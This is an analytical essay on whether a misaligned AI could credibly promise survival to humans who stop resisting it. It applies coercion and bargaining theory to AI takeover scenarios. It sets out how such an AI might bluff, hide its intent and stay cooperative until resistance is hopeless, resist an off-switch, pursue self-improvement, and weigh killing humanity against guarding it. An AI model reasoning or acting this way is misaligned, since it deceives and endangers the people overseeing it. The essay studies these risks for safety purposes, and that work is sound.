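# Whether a Misaligned AI Could Make Its Promises of Human Survival Credible

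## The promise of survival and what would make it credible

An AI is *misaligned* if its goals conflict with what humans want and it acts on those goals. Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* gives the usual reasons for thinking such a system possible. A modern AI system learns its goals indirectly, through an opaque training process, and those goals may match the developers' intent during training but depart from it in other situations. Whatever its goals are, the system could pursue them better with more power and resources, which humans want to keep for themselves.

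Goldstein focuses on AIs of middling power. A system much weaker than humanity poses little danger, and a vastly stronger one has no need to bargain. In the wide range between, an AI could mount cyberattacks, biological attacks or drone strikes, and people could still hit back by cutting its electricity, wrecking chip factories or destroying the computers it runs on. Such an AI might win a fight, but it would lose less if people did not resist, so it has a motive to negotiate.

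To get people to stop resisting, a misaligned AI would have to promise that those who comply will live, because a threat of death won't sway people who expect to die anyway. Two different kinds of system might make that promise in the same words. An *eliminator* plans to kill all humans once it can do so with little effort or risk. A *promise-keeper* would spare humans after winning because it had promised to. People who hear the promise have to work out which kind of system is making it, and whether an eliminator could restrict its own future actions so thoroughly that the difference would no longer matter.

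### Why a threat needs an assurance

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, that "One more step and I shoot" deters someone only if he also understands "And if you stop I won't." If the gunman means to fire either way, stopping won't help the other man, who may as well rush him. Scholars of coercion call the unspoken half of the threat the *assurance*, a promise that the harm will not come if the target complies. Schelling gave an example from home, where the vague threat of his anger sometimes kept his children in line, until one of them pointed out that he was already angry.

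If an army mines a border and waits, every quiet day confirms that staying on one's own side is safe. Schelling called this deterrence, and coined the word "compellence" for threats meant to make an opponent do something, or stop doing something he has already begun. An AI that wants people to lay down arms, hand over machines or let it out of a secure facility is making a compellent demand. Schelling thought the assurance that must accompany such a demand was much harder to demonstrate in advance, unless the coercer has a long record of keeping its word. Where compliance stretches over time, the coercer needs some pledge, guarantee or hostage to back its assurance. A promise not to exterminate people is about as hard a case as one could construct, because people comply now, the AI must refrain forever, and nobody would survive a breach to learn from it.

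Without a credible assurance, a threat can also provoke an attack. In Schelling's example of surprise attack, an enemy who believes the blow is coming regardless has more reason to strike first. Similarly, people who believed an AI meant to eliminate them whatever they did would fight sooner and accept heavier losses. In the preceding chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling noted that a victim has to know what the coercer wants and may need assurance about what it does not want. People can weigh a demand to "stop attacking the data centres", but "cooperate" could mean anything, including steps that leave them helpless.

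The record of human coercion suggests that this difficulty arises in practice. Pauly reports in *The Art of Coercion* (2025) that American threats have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 per cent of the time, depending on who counts, although nobody doubts the country's ability to carry them out. His explanation is that targets often expect punishment whatever they do. He describes an "assurance dilemma", in which making a threat more believable also makes the coercer's restraint harder to believe. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro tested a similar idea in 2018 on 1,028 Americans, who read about an imaginary crisis in which China demanded a group of disputed islands. The researchers varied which side was militarily stronger and how China had treated Vietnam after an earlier deal. Respondents were more willing to accept the demand when they found both the threat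 and the assurance credible, and giving China more power strengthened the threat while weakening the assurance. Because the respondents were members of the public imagining a dispute over islands, the result is little guide to how governments would act if everyone's life were at stake. But the tradeoff does not depend on what the dispute is about, and an AI that looks able to kill everyone faces an extreme form of it.

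### Comply or resist

Cebul and colleagues have the target ask two things: how likely is punishment if I refuse, and how likely is restraint if I give in? For a threat of extermination this reduces to one comparison. Let *q* be the chance that the AI keeps its promise to people who comply, and *r* the chance that people survive if they resist. Count survival as 1 and death as 0. Complying is then worth *q* and resisting is worth *r*, so people gain by complying only when

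*q* > *r*.

A threat lowers *r*, the right-hand side. The more terrible the AI's weapons, the lower *r* is and the less trust people need for giving in to be worthwhile. If they have a one-in-five chance of surviving a war, they should want a better than one-in-five chance that the promise holds. If they have only one chance in fifty, a promise they consider 95 per cent likely to be a lie is still worth taking. *The Art of Coercion* observes that states also accept a bigger risk of betrayal to escape a severer punishment, so assurances to them need not be perfectly credible. One of its cases is Iran, which curtailed its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, after the invasion of Iraq, although nobody had tried to assure it of anything. But Iran gave up only part of the work and moved the rest underground. A frightening enough threat can get some compliance with very little trust, but not when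 *q* = 0, because giving in then never improves anyone's chances, however small *r* becomes. And because of the assurance dilemma, the display of force that lowers *r* is likely to lower *q* too.

Neither *q* nor *r* starts from zero. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs seized power, about half of living people would die in expectation and the chance of extinction would be around 25 per cent. He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative question, so the figures deserve little weight. Still, anyone who shares his guess thinks that a victorious AI might well leave people alive without having promised anything. That possibility raises *q*, but it also raises *r*, since resisters who lose might also be spared. To matter, the promise itself has to increase the difference between the two.

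The simple inequality leaves out everything except staying alive. Most people would rather win than live under the rule of an AI that had defeated them. Suppose a human victory is worth 1, life under the AI is worth some fraction *v*, and death is worth 0. Resistance brings victory with chance *w* and defeat with survival with chance *s*, so that *r* = *w* + *s*. Complying now pays only if

*q* > *s* + *w*/*v*.

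If *w* and *s* are each 10 per cent and people value life under the AI half as much as victory, the promise must be more than 30 per cent likely to hold for compliance to be the better choice, compared with 20 per cent if they care only about survival. People who put a very low value on life under the AI may be unwilling to comply at any *q*, because the required probability can exceed 1.

The inequality also treats humanity as a single decision-maker, but an individual whose resistance will not change the outcome weighs different odds. A soldier may well be safer surrendering today even when the species would be safer if nobody surrendered. An AI could gain a lot from this difference between individual and collective safety without persuading humanity as a whole of anything.

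### Before, during and after the contest

How much trust the promise needs depends on when the AI makes it. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers the earliest point, when people could still shut the AI down. A young AI that is indifferent to human preferences could become a superintelligence if people let it. It offers to spend a good share of the universe's resources on a future they would find wonderful if they let it grow. Here humans hold nearly all the *leverage*, meaning the ability to withhold something the AI needs or to impose losses on it. They can refuse and go on living, so *r* is high and *q* would have to be higher.

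Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose that a reckless rival laboratory is two months from building its own superintelligence, which would wipe out both humanity and the first AI. Refusing a deal is no longer safe, so *r* has dropped and a deal looks attractive to both sides. They still advise against it. One reason is specific to this early stage. Before the AI has to keep its promise, its abilities will grow enormously and it may modify itself a good deal, so the system that makes the promise is not quite the one that must keep it. They compare the mature AI to an adult who feels no duty to keep promises made at the age of four. They ask readers to treat the analogy with caution, but even a sincere young AI may be unable to make promises on behalf of the system it becomes. Their short companion piece, *Can't we make the AI promise to be friendly?*, concludes more generally that leverage over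 a weak AI cannot constrain the choices open to it as a superintelligence.

During an open conflict the AI wants people to surrender, and they still have some leverage, though less. The blog Isegoria, in *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), reprints a passage in which Schelling contrasts "unconditional surrender" with "unconditional extermination". Once they were losing the Second World War, Italy, Japan and even Germany could no longer win, but they could make victory harder for the Allies, and both sides knew it. The losing countries could therefore bargain by offering to stop fighting early. Humans fighting an AI could make the same offer, but they would lose this leverage once they surrendered. Theorists of war call this a *commitment problem*, in which a deal that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one side will later gain by breaking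 it.

After the AI has won, it has little reason to promise anything, because people have little left to give or withhold. It may still find them useful for a while. Greenblatt suggests that killing fewer people could help an AI keep human allies during a transitional period. Mostly, though, this is when the AI decides whether to keep any earlier promise of survival, made in exchange for its release or for a surrender. By then *r*, the value of the human alternative, has fallen close to zero.

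### Two reasons to kill everyone

The AI's decision then depends on what it would gain by eliminating humans. In an earlier post, *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares gives two motives for an AI with no feelings towards humans. One is resources. The biosphere contains about ten times as much energy per square metre as a day's sunlight delivers, a figure Soares says he is recalling from memory. Even an AI that left the forests unburned would freeze the Earth if it enclosed the sun to collect its output. The other motive is safety. Humans alone might be no threat to the AI, but having built one superintelligence, they could build another that could threaten it. Soares thinks it would be easier to take people apart than to monitor them for ever while they tried to evade the monitoring.

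The two motives differ greatly in size. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who replied to the post, put the resource gain from killing humans at between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of what the AI could eventually command. He thought sparing people would set the AI back mainly by the delay needed to keep the planet habitable during rapid industrial growth, which he guessed would be closer to a month than a year. Redwood Research published similar figures, with a delay of probably less than a month and very likely less than a year, and a loss of well under a billionth of long-run resources. All of these are guesses, but they would have to be wrong by many orders of magnitude before sparing humans became a large sacrifice for an AI with no rivals. Christiano noted that in a race between several AIs, a head start of a few days might decide which one gets most of the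 resources, so even a short delay to spare humans could be ruinous.

By contrast, the safety motive is strongest when the AI is weak. A dominant AI could guard against a human-built rival using very few resources. Christiano thought a moderately advanced civilisation could use less than a trillionth of its resources to cut the chance of serious trouble from humans to well below one in a billion. Another participant in the discussion estimated that several superintelligent police per person would take few resources compared with feeding the person. An AI that has only just won, with patchy control of the world's factories and computers, has no such police. Christiano expected that weak AIs might find it hard to guard against humans without killing them, and Greenblatt says the same may be true of any AI short of total dominance. He adds that a tiny liking for humans could be enough to save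 them from industrial expansion, but probably not from an AI that felt threatened.

The AI's motive for betrayal therefore matters to anyone weighing its promise of survival. If betrayal would gain the AI only a billionth of its resources, a modest penalty would outweigh the gain. Fear of a rival superintelligence would be much harder to outweigh, and the AI will probably feel it most in the first days after a surrender.

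### Binding and credible

A promise is *binding* if, when the time comes to keep it, the AI cannot break it or would lose by breaking it. A promise is *credible* if the evidence humans have gives them good reason to expect that the AI will keep it. *Credible Commitments*, a set of lecture notes by the political scientist Branislav Slantchev, lists reducing one's own freedom of action and changing one's future payoffs among the ways to back a commitment. These correspond to the two ways a promise can be binding. A promise-keeper is bound in the second way, because it values keeping its word and would count breaking it as a loss.

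People can also believe a promise without good reason, or doubt one that the evidence supports, so the table sorts cases only by whether people believe the promise, not by whether their belief or doubt is justified.

| | People believe the promise | People do not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| **The promise binds** | Two programs read each other's code, and each cooperates only after proving that the other will | An AI has truly committed itself, but humans cannot tell it from a liar |
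| **The promise does not bind** | Libya gives up its nuclear programme in 2003; Western air power helps to topple its ruler in 2011 | Iraq in 2002–03 sees no sign that disarming would save its government |

So far, the agents whose promises are both binding and convincing are small programs. Yudkowsky and Soares describe FairBot, a program from a 2014 paper by their institute, which cooperates with another program if and only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Any two FairBots cooperate, even when their code has nothing in common. Being committed benefits each program because the other can verify the commitment. Humans cannot verify an AI's commitments in this way, as Yudkowsky and Soares stress.

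In Yudkowsky and Soares's story of the rival laboratory, even if the first AI has bound itself perfectly, the humans cannot tell a real commitment from a lie, a hallucination or an honest mistake about what the AI will think later. They compare the humans to the buyer of a used car. If a working car is worth $10,000 to her, a broken one is worth nothing and the asking price is $8,000, she should buy only if she thinks the chance that it works is above 80 per cent. When she cannot tell honest salesmen from crooks, the honest ones lose the sale too. The comply-or-resist inequality has the same form, with lives in place of money.

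Libya shows that a promise can be believed even when nothing binds those who make it. According to *The Art of Coercion*, Muammar Qaddafi suspected throughout the negotiations that the United States and Britain meant to disarm him and attack anyway, and the invasion of Iraq sharpened the suspicion. To reassure him, the two governments kept potential spoilers out of the talks and showed him how much they already knew about his weapons programme, so that he would lose less by confessing. He accepted the deal, but it included no penalty for the two governments if they later turned on him. Eight years later, during a civil war, their aircraft helped to bring him down. Cebul and colleagues say more cautiously that the United States "arguably" reneged. Either way, he had given up a weapons programme that might have made them hesitate.

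Cebul and colleagues cite the political scientist Robert Jervis, who observed that the United States would not promise to leave Saddam Hussein in power if he gave up his banned weapons, so Saddam had hardly any assurance to believe. During the 1990s, Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". Some evidence also suggests that he expected other powers to restrain the United States, so distrust may not have been his only reason for defiance.

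### What an eliminator would be willing to give up

A simple scoring example shows when an eliminator might want to bind itself. If it wins against human resistance, it gets 90, which allows for the damage and the risk of losing. If people do not resist and it then spares them, it gets 99. If they do not resist and it then eliminates them, it gets 100, the score for complete success. The resource estimates above would put the score for sparing people even closer to 100, but a one-point gap is easier to follow.

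By its own scoring, the AI gets 90 from a fight, 99 from keeping a promise that people believe, and 100 from betraying them once they have stood down. People who foresee the betrayal will resist, leaving the AI with 90, nine points less than if they could trust it. If people will believe only a binding promise, the AI has a reason to bind itself before the contest is settled, because it would give up one point later to gain nine now.

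The AI could also bluff. Suppose an unbacked promise has a chance *b* of ending the resistance and a binding one has a chance *c*. Suppose also that the binding promise applies only if people comply, so a failed offer does not weaken the AI's position in the fight. Bluffing is then worth 90 + 10*b* and binding is worth 90 + 9*c*, so binding is better when *c* is more than ten-ninths of *b*. If a bluff would work half the time, a binding promise has to work more than about 56 per cent of the time to be the better choice. If a bluff would work more than nine times in ten, no binding promise is worth making, even one that is sure to be believed.

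An eliminator therefore has reason to bind itself only if humans can tell binding promises from empty ones. If they respond to both in the same way, *c* equals *b* and bluffing always wins. *Can't we make the AI promise to be friendly?* makes the same argument without numbers, saying that humanity treats betrayers and dealkeepers alike, so there is no point in being a dealkeeper. But humans need only be slightly more likely to believe a binding promise. As the amount an AI gives up by sparing people shrinks towards the billionth that Christiano and Greenblatt suggest, even a tiny gain in belief makes binding worthwhile. An AI that cares nothing for humans would still be tempted to break an unbound promise, because it would take even a billionth if it lost nothing by doing so.

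A misaligned AI that has actually bound itself to let people survive may still prefer a world without them. But binding makes killing everyone either impossible or worse for the AI than leaving them alive, so its plan to kill them once that became easy and safe no longer works. That would be enough for people deciding whether to comply, provided they could verify it.

All of this depends on 99 being the right value for sparing people, which the safety motive puts in doubt. Suppose that survivors might build a rival AI that takes everything, leaving the first with nothing. If the chance of this is one in eleven, about 9 per cent, sparing people is worth 90, exactly what the AI expects from a fight. If the chance is higher, a binding promise would leave the AI worse off than fighting, so people can infer that any offer of survival is a bluff.

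An AI in that position might still make a deal if humans gave up whatever made them dangerous to it, such as advanced chips and the means to make them. The risk from survivors would then be near zero, so sparing them would again be worth close to 99 to the AI, and binding itself to its promise would be worth considering. But chips and factories also give humans much of their leverage, so people who surrendered them would be less able to hold the AI to its promise.

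## How growing power undermines a promise

If people hand over their chips and factories in return for their lives, the handover makes the AI stronger. Before it, the AI might lose ten points out of a hundred by fighting. A month later it might lose almost nothing, which would remove its main practical reason to keep its word. States face the same problem when a rival is growing stronger, and political scientists have a simple model of how this leads to war.

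### Why enemies can usually find a deal

War destroys things that both sides want, so both would do better to agree beforehand to whatever settlement the fighting eventually produces. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) took the central puzzle about war to be why states fight anyway. He found two convincing reasons why sensible leaders might fail to agree. They may know things about their own strength or determination that the other side does not, and have a motive to exaggerate them. Or they may face a commitment problem, where one side would later gain by breaking the deal. He thought prizes that nobody can divide were a weaker explanation, since the parties can usually add side payments or take turns.

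Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the standard arithmetic. Two sides dispute a pot worth 1. If they fight, the fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the pot and the winner takes what remains. Let the two sides be an AI and humanity, and let *p* be the AI's chance of winning. From a war,

the AI can expect *p*(1 − *d*), and humanity can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

The shares the two sides can expect from war add up to 1 − *d*. If they don't fight, they can also share the remaining *d*, so some division of the pot is always better for both than war. The AI won't accept less than *p*(1 − *d*), because it could expect that much by fighting, so the most humanity can get from a bargain is 1 − *p*(1 − *d*).

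When both sides know *p*, this arithmetic implies that a threatened party should always buy off its opponent, however large the concession. Powell doubts that history fits this prediction. During the 1930s Britain and France made growing concessions to Germany while they were unsure what Hitler wanted. British leaders became more willing to fight as they became surer of his aims. A few days before the war the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him". Some wars start because one side has learned enough about the other to give up on a deal. Better information about an AI could have the same effect, since people who discovered they were dealing with an eliminator would have no reason to bargain with it.

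### When one side is growing stronger

Suppose the AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the pot. From fighting, humanity can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and the AI 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Both would do better with a split of 0.66 to humanity and 0.34 to the AI, and that split can last if the AI's chance of winning stays at 30 per cent.

Now suppose everyone expects the AI's chance of winning to rise to 90 per cent next year. It could then expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from a war, so it won't settle for less, and humanity can keep at most 0.28. The AI may sincerely promise today to accept 0.34, but next year it could more than double its share by breaking the promise. People who foresee this will fight now, because they can expect 0.56 from war and at most 0.28 from any later bargain. The AI also loses, because it can expect only 0.24 from fighting now and would gladly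 have taken 0.34.

The rise has to be large to have this effect. If *p*′ is the AI's later chance of winning, fighting now beats the best later bargain when (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) is greater than 1 − *p*′(1 − *d*), which simplifies to

*p*′ − *p* > *d*/(1 − *d*).

If war would destroy a fifth of what the two sides are dividing, the AI's chance of winning has to rise by more than 25 percentage points before people do better to fight now. If war would destroy half, no rise is large enough, and people do better to wait even though they expect a poor bargain later. But this assumes a later war would be just as destructive. An AI that had spread copies of itself widely and built its own factories might be able to win quickly and with little damage to anything it wanted.

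As the AI's chance of winning approaches 1 and the cost of war approaches 0, humanity's share of any bargain disappears:

| AI's chance of winning | Share of the pot that war destroys | What people can expect from fighting | The most they can get from a bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

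People's bargaining power comes from their chance of winning a war and the damage the war would do, and in the bottom row both are close to zero. In the scoring example, the AI gives up one point in a hundred, or 0.01 of the pot, by sparing people. An AI in the third row would still rather spare them, because it would lose 0.06 by fighting. An AI in the bottom row would rather fight. If sparing people takes only a billionth of the AI's resources, as Christiano guessed, the AI would gain by killing them only if it were almost certain to win and would lose almost nothing in the war. So people would need very little leverage to protect themselves, though they might not be able to keep even that much against a superintelligence.

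The speed of a power shift matters because the party growing stronger can make concessions during the shift. Goldstein reports Fearon's 1996 argument that rational parties may still be able to bargain their way through such a shift if it is continuous. Suppose the pot yields 1 every year for fifty years, and whatever a war destroys stays destroyed. People who fight today can expect 0.56 a year, or 28 in all. People who make a deal can get at most the whole pot each year until the AI's chance of winning a war reaches 90 per cent, and at most 0.28 a year after that. If the shift takes two years, the deal is worth at most 15.4 and they should fight. If it takes twenty, the deal is worth up to 28.4, and a sufficiently generous AI could offer them enough to keep the peace.

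Such a deal avoids a war but doesn't protect people after the deal ends. They finish the twenty years with a much smaller share, and in the model the AI's chance of winning can keep rising. The payments also work only for things that people can enjoy in instalments. If the AI means to kill everyone in the twentieth year, no amount of wealth before then will seem fair to people who want humanity to survive.

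An AI that expects to grow more powerful also has a reason to delay negotiating. While people still have a good chance of winning, they will accept only a very convincing promise. Once the AI has a 90 per cent chance of winning, they may accept a promise they mostly disbelieve. An AI that intends to eliminate people might therefore do best to stay quiet and cooperative until their alternatives are bad enough that they would accept such a promise. If people expect this, they have even more reason to act early.

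### Why an AI's power might jump

Goldstein applies this model to AI and humanity and gives three reasons to expect a large and rapid shift. First, AI developers have found *scaling laws*, which describe how a language model's accuracy improves predictably with more training data and computing power. Companies can profit from better models, so they have a reason to keep spending. Second, some abilities seem to appear suddenly. In experiments he cites from 2022, models failed at certain tasks until they reached a particular size and then began to succeed. The third reason is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then speed up the work further.

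These are reasons to expect an AI's abilities to grow, but they don't by themselves show that its chance of winning a war will grow too. Goldstein acknowledges that there is no obvious way to convert a percentage of correct answers on a test into a percentage chance of victory. An AI might get much better at mathematics without becoming any harder to shut down. But a single advance, such as the ability to break into most of the world's computers, could suddenly change the military balance. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which kind of improvement is coming, and people who fear a sudden shift in power may act on that fear.

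Rapid shifts in power between states have often led to conflict. Goldstein quotes the political scientist Jack Levy, who found that leaders treat the speed of a rival's rise as a clue to how far it will go. A quick rise also gives them less time to arm, find allies or reach an understanding. In 1981 Israel bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq because it did not want to face an Iraq with nuclear weapons. The stronger a state expects its rival to become, the more tempting such an attack is, and a rival that expects to be attacked may strike first. An AI with years of growth ahead of it therefore has a reason to fear people while it is still weak, whatever it intends to do to them later.

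Levy's work also suggests that a declining power worries less about a rival that seems unlikely to overtake it. Other theorists add that a rising power has less reason to overturn the existing order if it profits from that order, for instance through trade. Neither point is very reassuring if the rival might become a superintelligence, which could overtake everyone and might soon be able to make for itself anything people could sell it.

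### Bargains that change the balance

In the worked example, the AI grows stronger whatever the two sides agree. But an agreement can also make one side stronger. In 1938 Czechoslovakia ceded the Sudetenland to Germany and, as *The Art of Coercion* notes, lost its border fortifications with the territory. Germany occupied the rest of the country the next year. Powell shows that a large, rapid shift in power leads to war through the same mechanism, whether the shift comes from economic growth or from a concession.

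Goldstein thinks the main disputes between people and AIs would be of this kind. An AI with almost any goal would want to improve itself, and people would want to prevent that because it would make the AI more powerful. He sees no obvious compromise, since even a small improvement would make the AI a little more powerful. An AI that accepts an off-switch faces the same problem in reverse, because it makes itself weaker and must then trust people not to use the switch for reasons it never agreed to.

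He may be too pessimistic about small steps. In the worked example, an increase of less than 25 percentage points in the AI's chance of winning did not make it worthwhile for people to fight. An agreement could in principle keep every step below that threshold by allowing the AI a limited improvement, followed by a pause and another round of bargaining. But each side would need to know how large a step was before agreeing to it, which is hard to measure for an AI that can suddenly acquire new abilities. People would also have to look beyond the next step, because a series of acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable result.

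A surrender to an AI shifts power more than any of these agreements would. People who lay down arms, reconnect power stations and give up their chip factories may move the AI from one of the upper rows of the table to the bottom row in weeks. In return, they get a promise about what happens afterward.

### What might slow the shift

To address power shifts, Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and restricting the use of AI to improve AI, which would rule out recursive self-improvement. In the model, this keeps the AI's chance of winning from rising suddenly, and could keep it low enough for people to retain real bargaining power. People would have to impose these limits before a conflict, while they can still do so without the AI's consent. Once an AI is strong enough to bargain, the limits become another concession that would weaken it, like an off-switch. Competing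 developers would also need a reason to accept limits that their rivals might ignore.

AI systems are hard to measure and their reasoning is opaque, so the two sides may disagree about who would win. People who think of AIs as obedient tools may also be overconfident. To address these causes of war, Goldstein recommends better tests, more research into how AI systems work internally, and war games. These would help with Fearon's problem of private information. But a commitment problem can cause a war even when both sides know everything about each other's strength, as in the worked example, where both know the AI's current and future chances of winning. More accurate measurement might even start a preventive war by showing people how quickly their position was getting worse.

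Goldstein also worries that AIs and humans would have trouble keeping a war limited. In his example, each side chooses between limited and total war. Each gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. A side that goes all out against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and the opponent gets nothing. Holding back is best only for a side that thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Human enemies can get above that level by relying on boundaries they both recognise, such as a river or the difference between soldiers and civilians, and by threatening to retaliate in kind. An AI may have no cities, territory or civilians, so people would have nothing equivalent to spare or to threaten. Goldstein suggests creating a similar symmetry by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica, or by publishing a list that matches human cities with particular clusters of computers.

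Finally, he suggests trade between humans and AIs, and either citizenship for AIs in existing democracies or a democratic state of their own, on the grounds that democracies almost never fight each other. The evidence for this comes only from human states, whose citizens can die in the wars they vote for. Even if the pattern held for AIs, a democracy whose power was growing fast could still gain by breaking its promises to a weaker neighbour.

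### Why a later superintelligence might ignore an early deal

The largest shift of power anyone has considered would occur if a young AI that people could shut down became a superintelligence. The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It argues that an AI that made a deal before such a shift would have no practical reason to honour it afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that an AI would value keeping its word for its own sake, but the practical argument doesn't depend on that doubt because it simply assumes an AI that cares only about other things. When its side of the deal comes due, the AI is too powerful for people to punish, and delivering would use up resources that it could spend on its own goals. People have already let it grow, so nothing it does now can affect whether they keep their side.

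Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to the last round of a repeated game. Two players who expect to deal with each other again can each punish the other's cheating in the next round, so both have a reason to behave. In a round they know is the last, that reason is gone and each can gain by cheating. Yudkowsky and Soares think the Europeans who drove Native Americans off land that treaties had guaranteed them saw themselves as in the last round. The Europeans wanted the land and had no spotless reputation to lose, and the tribes could no longer resist.

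The argument depends on the assumption that people will be unable to punish the AI. This is the case in the last row of the table, where the AI is nearly certain to win and would lose almost nothing by fighting. A superintelligence that already controlled its own power supply, factories and defences might well be in that position. But an AI could spend months or years in the rows above, depending on people for electricity and repairs, and during that time it would have a practical reason to keep its promise. That reason would disappear once the AI no longer needed people, so it could support a truce but not a permanent guarantee.

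Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that some European groups mostly kept their agreements with tribes, some of which still exist, and that many rulers rewarded foreign supporters they no longer needed. They attribute such cases partly to human emotions about honour, which they don't expect an AI to share. If they are right, these cases are weak evidence that an AI would keep its promises. The broken treaties are also imperfect evidence about AIs, because the Europeans wanted something valuable that the tribes had, whereas an AI might gain very little by killing people.

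That difference bears on the assumption that keeping the promise would take a lot of resources. The deal in the supplement would give humans a large fraction of the universe, while a promise only to leave them alive might take a billionth as much. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence won't give up even small quantities of resources when it can lie instead. This is correct if the AI has no reason at all to keep its promise. But the fewer resources the promise takes, the weaker the practical reason needed to justify keeping it, and with an amount this small it is harder to be confident that the AI would have no such reason.

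Sparing people could also take more resources than the people themselves use. Powell describes a separate cause of war in which a state attacks because defending itself indefinitely would take more resources than eliminating the threat once. An AI that feared a rival built by the survivors would face the same choice, especially just after people had complied.

By the time the AI has to keep its promise, people have already done their part, but Yudkowsky and Soares allow for one case in which it could still have a reason to keep it. If people had released the AI only because they could tell that it would keep its word, its release would have depended on its being that sort of AI. This fails if the superintelligence can look back and conclude that people would have released any AI that made the same promise. They think people are nowhere near being able to make such a judgement. The young AI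 might offer tools for reading its mind, but people couldn't tell whether the tools worked. It might offer to help build safeguards, but an AI clever enough to design good ones could also leave itself a way around them.

This makes the question sound all or nothing, but people might be able to judge an AI slightly better than chance. In the scoring example, even that would matter to an AI that could bind itself in advance. It would matter much less to an AI that only intended to keep its word, because that AI could change its mind after people had complied, when their judgement of it could no longer affect anything. So partial insight gives an AI a reason to bind itself early, if it can, but no reason to keep its promise later if it hasn't.

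Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a weak AI may be unable to make promises for the much smarter system it becomes. Their argument applies most clearly to a deal with a developer, because the AI would grow for years before it had to keep its promise. It applies less to an AI that demands surrender during a war and is already about as intelligent as it will get. People dealing with that AI could at least assume that the system making the promise would be the one deciding whether to keep it, but they would still be relying on it after giving up their means of resistance.

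### What people make of a powerful coercer's promise

This reasoning assumes that people notice when power makes a promise less reliable. The survey by Cebul and colleagues about China's demand for disputed islands offers some evidence that they do. Respondents played a policy adviser and learned which country was the stronger military power in the region. They also learned that China had either respected an earlier agreement with Vietnam over another group of islands or since pressed Vietnam for more.

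The respondents then rated, on a five-point scale, how likely China was to put pressure on American forces if the United States refused, and how likely it was to do so even if the United States gave way. They also chose among four responses, which ranged from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs. The basic regressions gave these effects, in points on each scale:

| | Belief in the assurance | Belief in the threat | Willingness to resist |
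|---|---|---|---|
| China is militarily stronger | −0.181 | +0.397 | −0.184 |
| China kept its agreement with Vietnam | +0.340 | −0.005 | −0.287 |

Power had a small effect on belief in the assurance, alone explaining less than 1 per cent of the variation in people's answers. China's record with Vietnam had a larger effect on belief in the assurance and no detectable effect on belief in the threat. In a simulation that held other factors at their averages, a record of restraint made people about 13 per cent less willing to resist.

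Greater power still reduced resistance overall, because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the assurance. The researchers caution that this may not happen in every crisis. The typical respondent thought China "as likely as not" to carry out its threat, so there was plenty of room for more power to make the threat more convincing. If people already believed a threat, more power might add little to it and still make the assurance harder to believe. An AI that had shown it could kill millions of people would be in that position, and any further display of strength might reduce people's trust in its promises more than it increased their fear.

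A survey about states can show that ordinary people consider a coercer's likely restraint, and roughly how they weigh it against strength. The researchers expect political leaders to reason further ahead and so to care about restraint at least as much. But the survey can't show how much anyone would trust an AI. The respondents knew a good deal about China, only a few islands were at stake, and conceding them would have left the United States about as strong as before. People facing an AI would have no comparable history to go on and might have to give up their means of defence.

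The large effect of a good record can be misleading. Cebul and colleagues distinguish two ways a reputation for restraint can make a promise more believable. It can signal that the coercer has limited aims, or it can be something valuable that the coercer would lose by breaking its word. Only the second eases a commitment problem. An eliminator that had kept a dozen small agreements might raise people's belief in its promise by more than its power lowered it, but if it no longer needed the reputation after winning, the promise would be no more binding than before.

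Reid Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* adds that a coercer can fail to reassure people even when giving in would not change the balance of power. Pauly traces the fear of being punished anyway to several sources, including the coercer making more than one demand. In the 1970s and 1980s, other governments wanted South Africa to stop developing nuclear weapons and also to end apartheid. South African leaders concluded that giving way on nuclear weapons would bring no relief from economic sanctions, because they would still face them over apartheid, and they secretly built a nuclear arsenal. The Reagan administration tried to separate the two issues in the mid-1980s, until Congress passed comprehensive anti-apartheid sanctions.

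An AI could have the same problem. Suppose it demands an end to attacks on its data centres but also fears people's ability to build a rival. Stopping the attacks would not remove that fear, so people would have reason to expect punishment whether they stopped or not. Pauly advises coercers to attach a separate punishment to each demand, so that meeting one demand removes one punishment. This is impossible if the only threat is extinction, because extinction can't be divided into separate punishments. An AI that wanted to follow his advice would have to begin with smaller threats and smaller demands.

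The fear also arises because the coercer may not control everyone on its own side. In 1757 a French general, Louis-Joseph de Montcalm, agreed to let the British garrison of Fort William Henry, in North America, leave after it surrendered. His Native allies, who had travelled hundreds of miles to fight for plunder and had no part in the agreement, attacked the retreating columns and killed or wounded dozens of people. Pauly attributes the attack to a disagreement between the allies, not to a French trick.

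The risk is greater when many AIs are involved, each with its own goals. Goldstein recommends building AI systems with a wide range of designs, so that they would find it hard to cooperate in a revolt. This might well reduce AIs' chance of winning a war, but it would also make it harder for any one of them to guarantee the safety of people who had surrendered to it, because the others would not have agreed to anything.

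## When sparing humans would serve the AI's own ends

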